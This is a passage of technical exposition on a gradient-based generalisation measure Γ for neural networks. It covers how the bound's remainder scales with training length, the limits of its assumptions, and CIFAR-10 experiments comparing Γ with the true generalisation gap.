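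The remainder ε_T limits how long training may last. For a non-convex loss, ε_T is of order n^(−3/4) if T stays fixed as n grows and n^(−1/2) if T grows like log n, up to logarithmic factors. At T = √n it is of order n^(−1/4), and at T = n it no longer shrinks. The theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the weights. It therefore does not cover ReLU networks, which fail the smoothness condition, or the logistic loss, which has no upper bound.

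Depth does not appear explicitly in the theorem, but it affects the gradients and the constants in ε_T. In the model of Frei and colleagues, the total squared norm of the gradients near initialisation does not grow with depth when θ is at most of order 1/L, so depth would not increase Γ there. Far from initialisation, one has to measure the gradients, and the theorem does not guarantee that they become small or that training reaches a low loss.

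In experiments, Γ followed the true gap closely. Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 400 hidden units to distinguish cats from dogs in 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. Γ and the gap both rose at first and then levelled off. The spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues was about 12,557 for the same network. When Chen and colleagues replaced some labels with random ones, both Γ and the gap grew with the share of random labels, because wrong labels keep the gradients large for longer. Γ therefore distinguishes training on true labels from training on random ones, the two cases that Zhang and colleagues compared in 2016.

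Chen and colleagues also calculated Γ for an 18-layer residual network trained on all of CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, and again it rose and fell with the gap. But their theorem for stochastic training has a remainder of order T/√n, which is not small for a long run, and this network uses ReLU units. So Γ is a useful indicator of overfitting here and requires no test data, but it is not a proven bound on the network's error.
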